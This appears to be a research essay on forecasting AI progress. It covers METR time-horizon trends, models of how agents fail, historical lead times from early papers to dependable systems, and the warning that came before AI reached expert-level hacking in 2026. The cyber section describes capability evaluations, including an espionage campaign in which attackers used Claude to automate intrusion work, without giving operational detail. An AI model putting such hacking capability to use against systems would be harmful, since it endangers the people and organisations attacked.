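That ratio is probably too high. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, which would make the ratio a little over 4. Noise in the human times has a similar effect. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three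 of the true length, and a rough correction for this gave a ratio of 6. At the late-2026 pace, these lower ratios put the lag between about 7 and 12 months.

An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would not change the ratio. The doubling time also seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

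Some doublings in task length are harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reported that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It is therefore risky to combine a ratio from short tasks with a doubling time from long ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons fall on either side of 30 minutes, so the ratio between them may not hold for tasks that take a day.

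METR's measurements allow one direct check on the formula. In March 2025, the best model METR had tested succeeded half the time on tasks of just under an hour. On 20 February 2026, METR first posted results for Opus 4.6, which succeeded 80% of the time on slightly longer tasks. The lead time from 50% to 80% on one-hour tasks was therefore at most about eleven months, a bit less than the 14 months that Ord's calculation implied, as one would expect if the doubling time was getting shorter. The comparison is approximate because METR enlarged its task set between the two measurements.

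### A half-life for AI agents

Estimating the lag for 90% or 99% requires some theory of why agents fail. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains, much as a radioactive atom has a constant risk of decaying. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would make sense if long tasks consist of many steps, any failed step ruins the whole task, and agents seldom recover from mistakes.

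Solving for the length at which success is *p* gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*), so *R* is 1/log₂(1/*p*). For 80% success, log₂(1.25) is 0.32, *R* is 3.1 and the lag is 1.6 doublings.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Lag at 7 months | Lag at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
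| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

Above 99%, each additional nine in the required success rate cuts the permitted failure rate to a tenth and adds 3.3 doublings. Those doublings take almost two years at the old pace and one year at the new pace.

Ord found that the model fitted METR's 2025 data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The later ratios in METR's data are harder to reconcile with the model, even after the corrections for noise.

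Ord has since changed his mind. Another analyst, Gus Hamilton, fitted a more flexible curve, which amounts to

success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *κ* is below 1, the risk per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents do worse than his first model implied on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, which are the tasks that matter for dependability. The new curve divides every lag in the table by *κ*, so with a *κ* of 0.6, success at 99% is 10.2 doublings behind instead of 6.1. That is about six years at seven months per doubling, or three years at 3.6 months.

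Zhao showed that you can't tell from the curve whether the risk falls during a task. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, the combined results give the same flattened curve. This hardly matters for predicting when the average task will become dependable, since the lag depends only on the overall curve. It matters more for working out what would shorten the lag, because better recovery from mistakes and broader skills are different improvements.

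Steps can also become less reliable when they are part of a longer task, so a long task is not just a string of short ones. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models doing realistic work, but it suggests that success on short tasks can lead us to overestimate reliability on long ones.

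### Why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 1% failure rate accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks or a different choice of curve could also change the result a lot. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but that is a guess about the rate of growth and doesn't give the size of the gap.

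The gap is very sensitive to the choice of curve. Extending METR's own curve from an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon puts the 99% horizon 6.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon. Starting from a tenth puts it about 11 doublings behind. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, those lags are 24 and 40 months. The two estimates therefore differ by about five months at 80% and 16 months at 99%.

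A more basic difficulty with describing a model by one success rate is that its reliability varies between tasks, even tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding from Fithian's analysis, in which all the attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

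A 50% average success rate can include tasks that GPT-5 always solves, where success is already dependable, and tasks it always fails, where retrying is useless. The average doesn't show when GPT-5 will start solving the second group. The lag formula applies to the average task of a given length, so using it to predict when a specific capability will arrive would be a mistake.

A model that succeeds only some of the time can still be dependable in practice if its answers are easy to check. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model repeatedly and discard the failures, so for that purpose the lag between occasional and dependable success may be close to zero. This doesn't work for a company whose agent sends payments or deletes files, because failed attempts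 have real effects.

### Passing the test and doing the job

Automatic scoring misses some of what makes work usable. When software maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed the SWE-bench tests, they rejected half of it for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that rejection rate held at every skill level, a model that passed 80% of the tests would produce acceptable code only 40% of the time. Maintainers also reject some human-written code, so a human programmer might not have scored 100% either. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

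OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were thus succeeding more often on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This implies that the length of tasks they could complete at a given success rate doubled in less than seven months, provided that the mix of tasks stayed about the same.

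The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the software that serves finished models to users.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He found that, for the same models at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the late-2026 pace, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

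This seems right about the direction, but the size is doubtful. The long horizons in the comparison are extrapolations, not METR measurements. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do as described. If more than a fifth of the requests at some length are impossible, no model can reach 80% success at that length. This problem affects the 46% and 35% success rates less, and they show fairly rapid improvement.

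Still, other tests on real work also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

METR added tasks that require judgement to its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised coverage by MIT Technology Review. The same summary described models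 from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" on this task and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Both statements can be true only if the bar is somewhat lower than what METR's staff would actually use.

One likely reason for the lag is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. It may take months to find out whether a research direction is good, which leaves little to reward in training. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If so, people will have less warning before models become good at them, because there will be no reliable trend to extrapolate.

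### Fifteen years from the desert to the taxi

Driverless cars are a well-known case of a long wait between a convincing demonstration and a dependable service. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one travelled about seven miles. In the next race, on 8 October 2005, four vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a fifth finished the following day. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. In 2009 Google began a driverless-car project that later became the company Waymo. Waymo opened paid rides without a human driver to the general public in the Phoenix area on 8 October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win.

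Ord's half-life helps explain why this took so long. Suppose, for illustration, that the best car of 2005 had an even chance of driving 132 miles without a serious mistake, and that a taxi service needs cars with an even chance of driving a million. The half-life then has to grow by a factor of about 7,600, or 13 doublings. Doing that in fifteen years means one doubling every 14 months, so progress may have been quite fast even though the wait was long.

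City streets are also harder than an empty desert course, and Waymo needed permits, vehicles and customers as well as better software, so the purely technical lag was shorter than the fifteen years. Software agents don't need a fleet of cars, but companies that want to use them for dangerous or expensive work will face some of the same delays.

By 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). If arrival means being safer than people on average, driverless cars have clearly arrived.

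On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though its cars were still running on city streets a week later. Construction closures are too rare to change an average over 270 million miles much, but a car that can't handle them isn't yet dependable on a freeway, more than twenty-one years after the desert race.

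## How much notice did research papers and prototypes give?

Research papers have often given years of notice of a new capability. In the five cases below, a result that convinced specialists came between six months and about five years after an early paper showing the idea. In four of them, the public got a dependable system roughly two to four years after that result. It was hard to know which papers to take seriously, since similar ones led nowhere. AI companies seem to disclose less than they did in 2024, so the first public sign of a future capability may be the finished product.

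### Go

By 2014, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. They picked moves by simulating thousands of random continuations of the game, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. In December of that year, two groups posted preprints on a different approach, training a neural network to predict an expert's next move from the board position. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reported accuracies of 41% and 44% on two collections of games. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% with a larger network, which was about as accurate as one of the researchers, a 6-dan player.

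The larger network didn't look ahead at all, but it was about as strong as MoGo, an early Monte Carlo program, running 100,000 simulations per move. Against Pachi, one of the best programs of the time, it won only 11% of games with the same number of simulations. Those results alone didn't suggest that a professional was about to lose. The better warning was how much the network gained from being larger, measured here by its games against the traditional program GNU Go:

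| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, narrow | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, wide | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, wide | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, wide | 55.2% | 97.2% |

An 18-point rise in accuracy took the network from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game. It also did almost as well on new games as on those it had trained on, which Maddison and colleagues took as a sign that it could improve further.

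The AI company DeepMind then built AlphaGo, which combined networks of this kind with search and trained by playing games against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the match private until 27 January 2016, when Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the win as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. All four researchers on Maddison and colleagues' preprint were also on the AlphaGo paper, so the preprint was more or less an early progress report from the team that succeeded.

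The result still surprised specialists. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* quoted David Fotland, who had written a Go program, calling the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thought the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined existing ingredients. Both can be right, since the ingredients were public but outsiders hadn't seen how strong they would be together. Six weeks before the match, Fotland still expected Lee to win.

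Anyone could download a program of this strength from 2 May 2018, when Facebook released ELF OpenGo. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported that the program, running on a single graphics chip, had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. It also beat the strongest program previously available to the public 198 games to 2.

A perfect record over a few games is weaker evidence than it looks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calculated that ELF OpenGo's later 20–0 record only supports a win rate of at least 83% against such players, with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 77% for the original 14 games. As the paper's title suggests, opponents trained to exploit a program's weaknesses could beat Go programs stronger than any human, so "dependable" here applies only to games against people who play normally.

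### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose function depends on the shape it folds into. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins while laboratories determine them by experiment. Zhou, Litfin and Zhan (2023), in *3 = 1 + 2*, reviewed the contest's scores, which run from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the trend rose from about 27 in 1996 to 32 in 2016. At that pace, it would have taken another 212 years to reach 85, which they treat as laboratory accuracy. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 65 in December 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 85 two years later.

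The trend line therefore gave no useful warning, but progress on component skills was more informative. One such skill is predicting the contact map, which shows which parts of the chain end up close together. In September 2016, the preprint *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* applied a very deep neural network to this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best contact maps in the contest jumped at about that time. Predictions of the angles along the chain had also improved, with the average error for one angle falling from 54 degrees to 20 over 15 years.

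Zhou and colleagues argue that this work foreshadowed AlphaFold. Their argument is somewhat weaker because they made it after AlphaFold had succeeded, and several of the forerunners they credit are their own methods. Still, CASP's assessors had been scoring contact maps since 1996, so the 2016 jump was visible when it happened.

AlphaFold's win in 2018 convinced specialists that something had changed. It scored 52.8 on a combined measure of how far teams beat the average, while the next group scored 36.6, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. In November 2020, the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had matched laboratory accuracy on about two-thirds of the proteins (CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020)). Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped assess the entries, called the result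 astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The contest is held only every two years, so outsiders had no comparable public test of DeepMind's progress in between.

DeepMind published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* in July 2021 and released the code. AlphaFold 2 did somewhat less than the phrase "protein folding" suggests. Zhou and colleagues point out that it is accurate only for proteins with many known relatives, and that it can't predict how a harmful mutation changes a protein's shape. Structure prediction is close to solved for single, compact units of protein. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reported that entrants in that later CASP round got none of the overall folds wrong.

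### Pictures, reasoning and web browsing

*Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, November 2015) described a network trained to draw pictures from captions. The pictures were only 32 pixels across, and it was hard to tell the cats from the dogs. But the network could draw scenes not in its training data, such as a stop sign flying in a blue sky.

OpenAI's *DALL·E* presented a far better system in January 2021. Its examples were the 32 that another model ranked best out of 512 attempts, so they made DALL·E look more reliable than it was. OpenAI also acknowledged that it succeeded much less often as captions mentioned more objects, because it mixed up which colour belonged to which object.

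That weakness lasted for years. The GenEval benchmark checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 1, available to developers from April 2025, scored 84% overall but only 61% on giving each object its own attributes. A method that repeatedly refines its pictures later reached 94% overall, according to *RAISE* (2026).

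Step-by-step reasoning developed faster. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, December 2021) tested language models that wrote intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. The scratchpad let a model use more computation on harder problems, instead of the same amount on every problem. After training, models correctly predicted the output of short artificial programs 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad, compared with 20% without one.

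The paper also reported that, on real programs with few training examples, the scratchpad model got 5% right, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. The scratchpad model did much better after the researchers added training examples from programs it had written itself, so readers could have found support in the preprint for either scepticism or enthusiasm.

Google's Minerva made the idea of writing out intermediate steps convincing in June 2022, when it scored above 50% on the MATH benchmark. OpenAI released o1 27 months later, in September 2024. One thing missing in 2021 was a way to catch mistakes. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scratchpads store earlier results but don't check that each step follows from the last. Reinforcement learning probably helped by making models more likely to produce the chains of steps that ended in right answers.

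Web-using agents took longer. *WebGPT* (December 2021) described a model that used a browser to answer questions and learned from human feedback. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click through websites for a customer, as a research preview in January 2025. Several companies sold such agents in 2025 and 2026, but it's hard to say whether or when they became dependable. Epoch AI's test on its own office work suggests that they haven't, though that work involved more than browsing.

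### What the short intervals had in common

| Capability | Early paper | Convincing result | Dependable public system | Paper to convincing result | Convincing result to public system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | December 2014 | 27 January 2016 | 2 May 2018 | 13 months | 27 months |
| Protein structure | September 2016 | December 2018 | July 2021 | 27 months | 31 months |
| Pictures from captions | November 2015 | January 2021 | By April 2025 | 62 months | At most 51 months |
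| Step-by-step reasoning | December 2021 | June 2022 | September 2024 | 6 months | 27 months |
| Web browsing | December 2021 | January 2025 | Unclear | 37 months | Unclear |

The time from paper to convincing result varies tenfold, while the time from convincing result to public system varies by less than a factor of two. Someone who ignored the preprints and waited for a convincing result would still have had more than two years before the public could use a dependable system. Choosing the milestones takes judgement, though. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2, the successor to DALL·E, to the general public in September 2022. If that counts as the arrival of picture generation, the second interval for that capability drops from 51 months to 20.

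Measuring lead time to public release also overstates the notice for anyone worried about what a developer can do privately. When AlphaGo beat Lee, the public had known about it for only six weeks, and Facebook's release was still more than two years away.

Go had nearly everything that makes progress fast. Performance kept improving as networks grew, the rules determined who had won, the program could generate its own training games, and DeepMind was willing to pay for the computing. Image generation lacked an equally good measure of success, and Mansimov and colleagues noted that every available method had drawbacks. Measurement was still a problem in 2026. *EPIC* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's automatic grader had rejected, it rated 190 of them acceptable. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, but a disagreement that large makes it hard to know how good a system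 is.

Automatic checking alone wasn't enough for quick progress. Programs could already check answers to maths problems in 2021, but getting from the scratchpad to o1 took almost three years. Investment seems to have mattered as well. Four researchers at the University of Toronto made the 32-pixel pictures, and the convincing version came from a company that trained a 12-billion-parameter model. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of checking and investment, especially since companies prefer to invest where they can measure progress.

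### Papers that led nowhere

Neural networks for Go had looked promising long before 2014. Maddison and colleagues describe earlier attempts from 1994, 1996 and 2008. The 2008 network predicted 34.6% of expert moves, which matched the best programs of its day, but it couldn't play at a reasonable level.

Whether these three papers were false alarms depends on the deadline. Counting the two preprints from 2014, two of the five papers led to a program that beat a professional within five years, three did within ten, and all five did within 22. These figures overstate the value of such papers as early signals, because all five come from the history of a problem that researchers eventually solved. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many promising papers across the whole field of AI led nowhere.

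Neural Turing Machines were widely noticed but didn't live up to their promise. In 2014, DeepMind researchers gave a neural network a separate memory it could read and write, so that it could learn simple algorithms. Seven years later, Nye and colleagues noted that small errors can build up when such systems run for a long time. Their scratchpad did a similar job with plain text and an ordinary language model. Someone who read the 2014 paper as a sign that neural networks would learn to work through long calculations was right about the capability, but wrong about the method and expected it most of a decade too early.

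A success in one field can also wrongly suggest that a neighboring field will soon follow. After AlphaFold 2 succeeded with proteins, many groups tried similar methods on RNA, a molecule related to DNA that folds into complicated shapes as proteins do. Zhou and colleagues reported that 18 of the 27 RNA methods at the next CASP contest used AI, but the top four all used traditional energy calculations. If the two kinds of method had been equally good, there would have been less than a 1% chance of traditional methods taking all four top places.

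RNA prediction had the same contest, the same kind of automatic scoring and plenty of interested researchers, but much less data. RNA made up only 3% of the known structures, and RNA sequences also carry less information. Zhou and colleagues expected AI to do well on RNA eventually, with more data and better algorithms. A useful question when judging a new prototype is therefore whether the new problem has the kind of data that the original success relied on.

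### When companies stop publishing

Secrecy shortens the notice outsiders get without changing when a capability arrives. If a company publishes nothing until it launches a product, outsiders get no notice, however long the work took.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figures on openness. It scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models.

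These averages don't show a simple trend. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies writing reports specially for the index. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But scores also fell for companies that had been in the index before: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Some companies stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

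The index mostly covers what companies disclose about finished models, so it is only indirect evidence of whether they still publish new methods. Work on reasoning provides more direct evidence. Nye and colleagues, most of them at Google, published their training set-up and the experiments that went badly. OpenAI announced o1 with impressive scores but too little detail for others to reproduce the training. When an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in 2026, the public learned what the model could do from the proof.

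Universities can make up for some of this secrecy. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, had the same idea about Go as Maddison and colleagues and posted it in the same month, so it would have become public even if DeepMind had published nothing. But their network was smaller and predicted fewer moves correctly, and the clearest warning in Go came from how performance changed as networks grew. By 2020 that kind of experiment had become too expensive for most universities. Zhou and colleagues noted that few academic groups could have afforded to train AlphaFold 2. Academic papers will probably keep revealing new ideas, but outsiders may have to rely on companies to learn how well they work at full scale.

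## How much warning came before AI could hack at expert level?

AI reached roughly expert-level hacking in April 2026, a little over two years after the best models struggled with exercises for apprentices. The earliest public evidence strong enough to act on came eight months before AI reached that level, from a US government contest to find and repair software flaws. A forecast made by extending a trend line would have put the capability about seven months later than it came. Most organisations had some extra time, because AI-assisted attacks didn't rise noticeably until September.

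To break into a system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in some software and then exploit it, which means using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Defenders look for the same flaws to repair them, so progress in finding flaws helps both sides.

### Exercises for apprentices and experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Many of the test tasks copy the format of hacking contests, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades each task by how much experience a person would need to complete it. Apprentice tasks need less than a year, and expert tasks usually need more than ten years.

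AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks at under 9% in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert-level one before April 2025.

The early scores gave little warning of expert-level hacking. A model that fails nine in ten apprentice tasks is of little use to a criminal, and the rise between late 2023 and early 2024 was too small to suggest the gains that followed. The scores also understated what models could do. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model and raised its score by nearly ten percentage points. Google's researchers had raised scores in a similar way on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark in 2024.

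AISI published this record on 18 December 2025 (*AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). It also reported that models still struggled with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI tested models separately on three of the nine stages of one range. They were getting better at the easiest stage but seldom managed the other two. A reader could reasonably have concluded that AI was learning the separate skills but was still some way from a complete attack.

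### A contest to find and repair flaws

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, teams had to build systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. The organisers planted artificial flaws in copies of widely used programs, and the systems sometimes found real ones too. The semifinal results below come from DARPA (2024). The final results and all the percentages come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

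| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The single real flaw found in 2024 was in SQLite3, a very common database program, and could have been found by luck. A year later the total was 18, too many to be luck, and every team in the final found at least one. The average cost was about $152 per task.

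The percentages combine all the teams' finds, so no single system necessarily found 86% of the planted flaws. But the improvement is more impressive because only seven systems competed in the final, down from nearly 40 in the semifinal. Specialists had spent two years building these systems, which combined language models with older security tools, so the results showed what experts could achieve with AI rather than what a general model could do by itself. The contest also rewarded finding and repairing flaws, so it gave little direct evidence of whether AI could break into a network.

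*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of research and incidents, lists three more pieces of evidence from real software over the winter. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. In January 2026, it emerged that the startup AISLE had found all 12 flaws announced in one release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Some dated from 1998. Claude Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software that automated tools had already tested extensively. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the February release of Opus 4.6 as a notable jump.

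Official opinion was shifting at about the same time. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in its 2025 edition but covered real incidents in the 2026 one.

### Eight months per doubling, then 4.7

AISI also measured time horizons for cyber tasks, using METR's method. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Both figures are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

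The revision roughly doubles a one-year forecast, because a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8 times in that period, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. Leaving out any single model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the new figure didn't depend on one model's results. But AISI kept the February estimate internal until after the jump in April, so outsiders who made plans that winter had the eight-month figure, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described as an upper bound.

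Even the faster estimate was too slow. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at the February rate and 39 months at the November rate. But about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more.

Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and AISI had timed only some of them with human experts. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released. These problems could account for some of the difference between seven months and 23, though probably not most of it. AISI had also limited how much text the models could read and write on each task. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

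### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described AI models as now able to beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

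Anthropic worried more about the model turning flaws into complete attacks than about it finding them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to build these attacks was one of the main reasons for its restricted release.

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but AISI's tests supported the basic claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

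7 April is therefore a sensible arrival date, with some reservations. A success rate of 73% is below the 80% that often counts as dependable. Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks, so the capability existed before the public heard of it. The simulated networks had no defenders, so it remained unclear whether the model could attack a well-protected company.

AISI built a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company with stronger security and has no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that these two OpenAI models broke in on every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI took five months to build the range, and models solved it the first time it was used, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2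 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, some standard protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. So AI may not yet be able to break into a well-defended company. For the weaker threshold that the models did pass, the lead time was negative, because AISI published the result 89 days after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

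### What "seven months ahead of trend" means

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, reviewed the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a cyber version of its capabilities index. It then drew a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025 and compared Mythos Preview with the line:

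months ahead = (model's score − trend's value on the release date) / trend's rise per month

Warning came about seven months before AI could hack at expert level, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

In mid-December 2025, a bank could have used this line to decide when its defences needed to be ready for a model as good at exploitation as Mythos Preview. The line reaches that score in about November 2026, so the bank would have planned on nearly eleven months but had less than four. The ends of the interval give target dates of July 2026 and May 2027, both of which would have been too late.

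No real bank could have made such an exact forecast, because Epoch drew the trend line afterwards and some of the benchmarks were new. But the example shows how a jump affects someone who relies on extrapolation. If a model arrives seven months ahead of trend, every plan based on the trend loses seven months, and a plan with less than seven months left has no time. Preparing for a date well before the one the line gave would have been safer, though nobody knew in advance how much earlier that date should be.

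Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was not a break in the trend, given the time that had passed and that developers could again make models larger. He added that this renewed ability was in effect a trend break of its own. If he is right, the best warning sign was developers starting to train much larger models, which outsiders often can't see.

Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview had brought a large practical gain in finding flaws. Every benchmark for that skill was close to its ceiling. The model's users reported many more flaws, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence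 that the model was much better than those tools.

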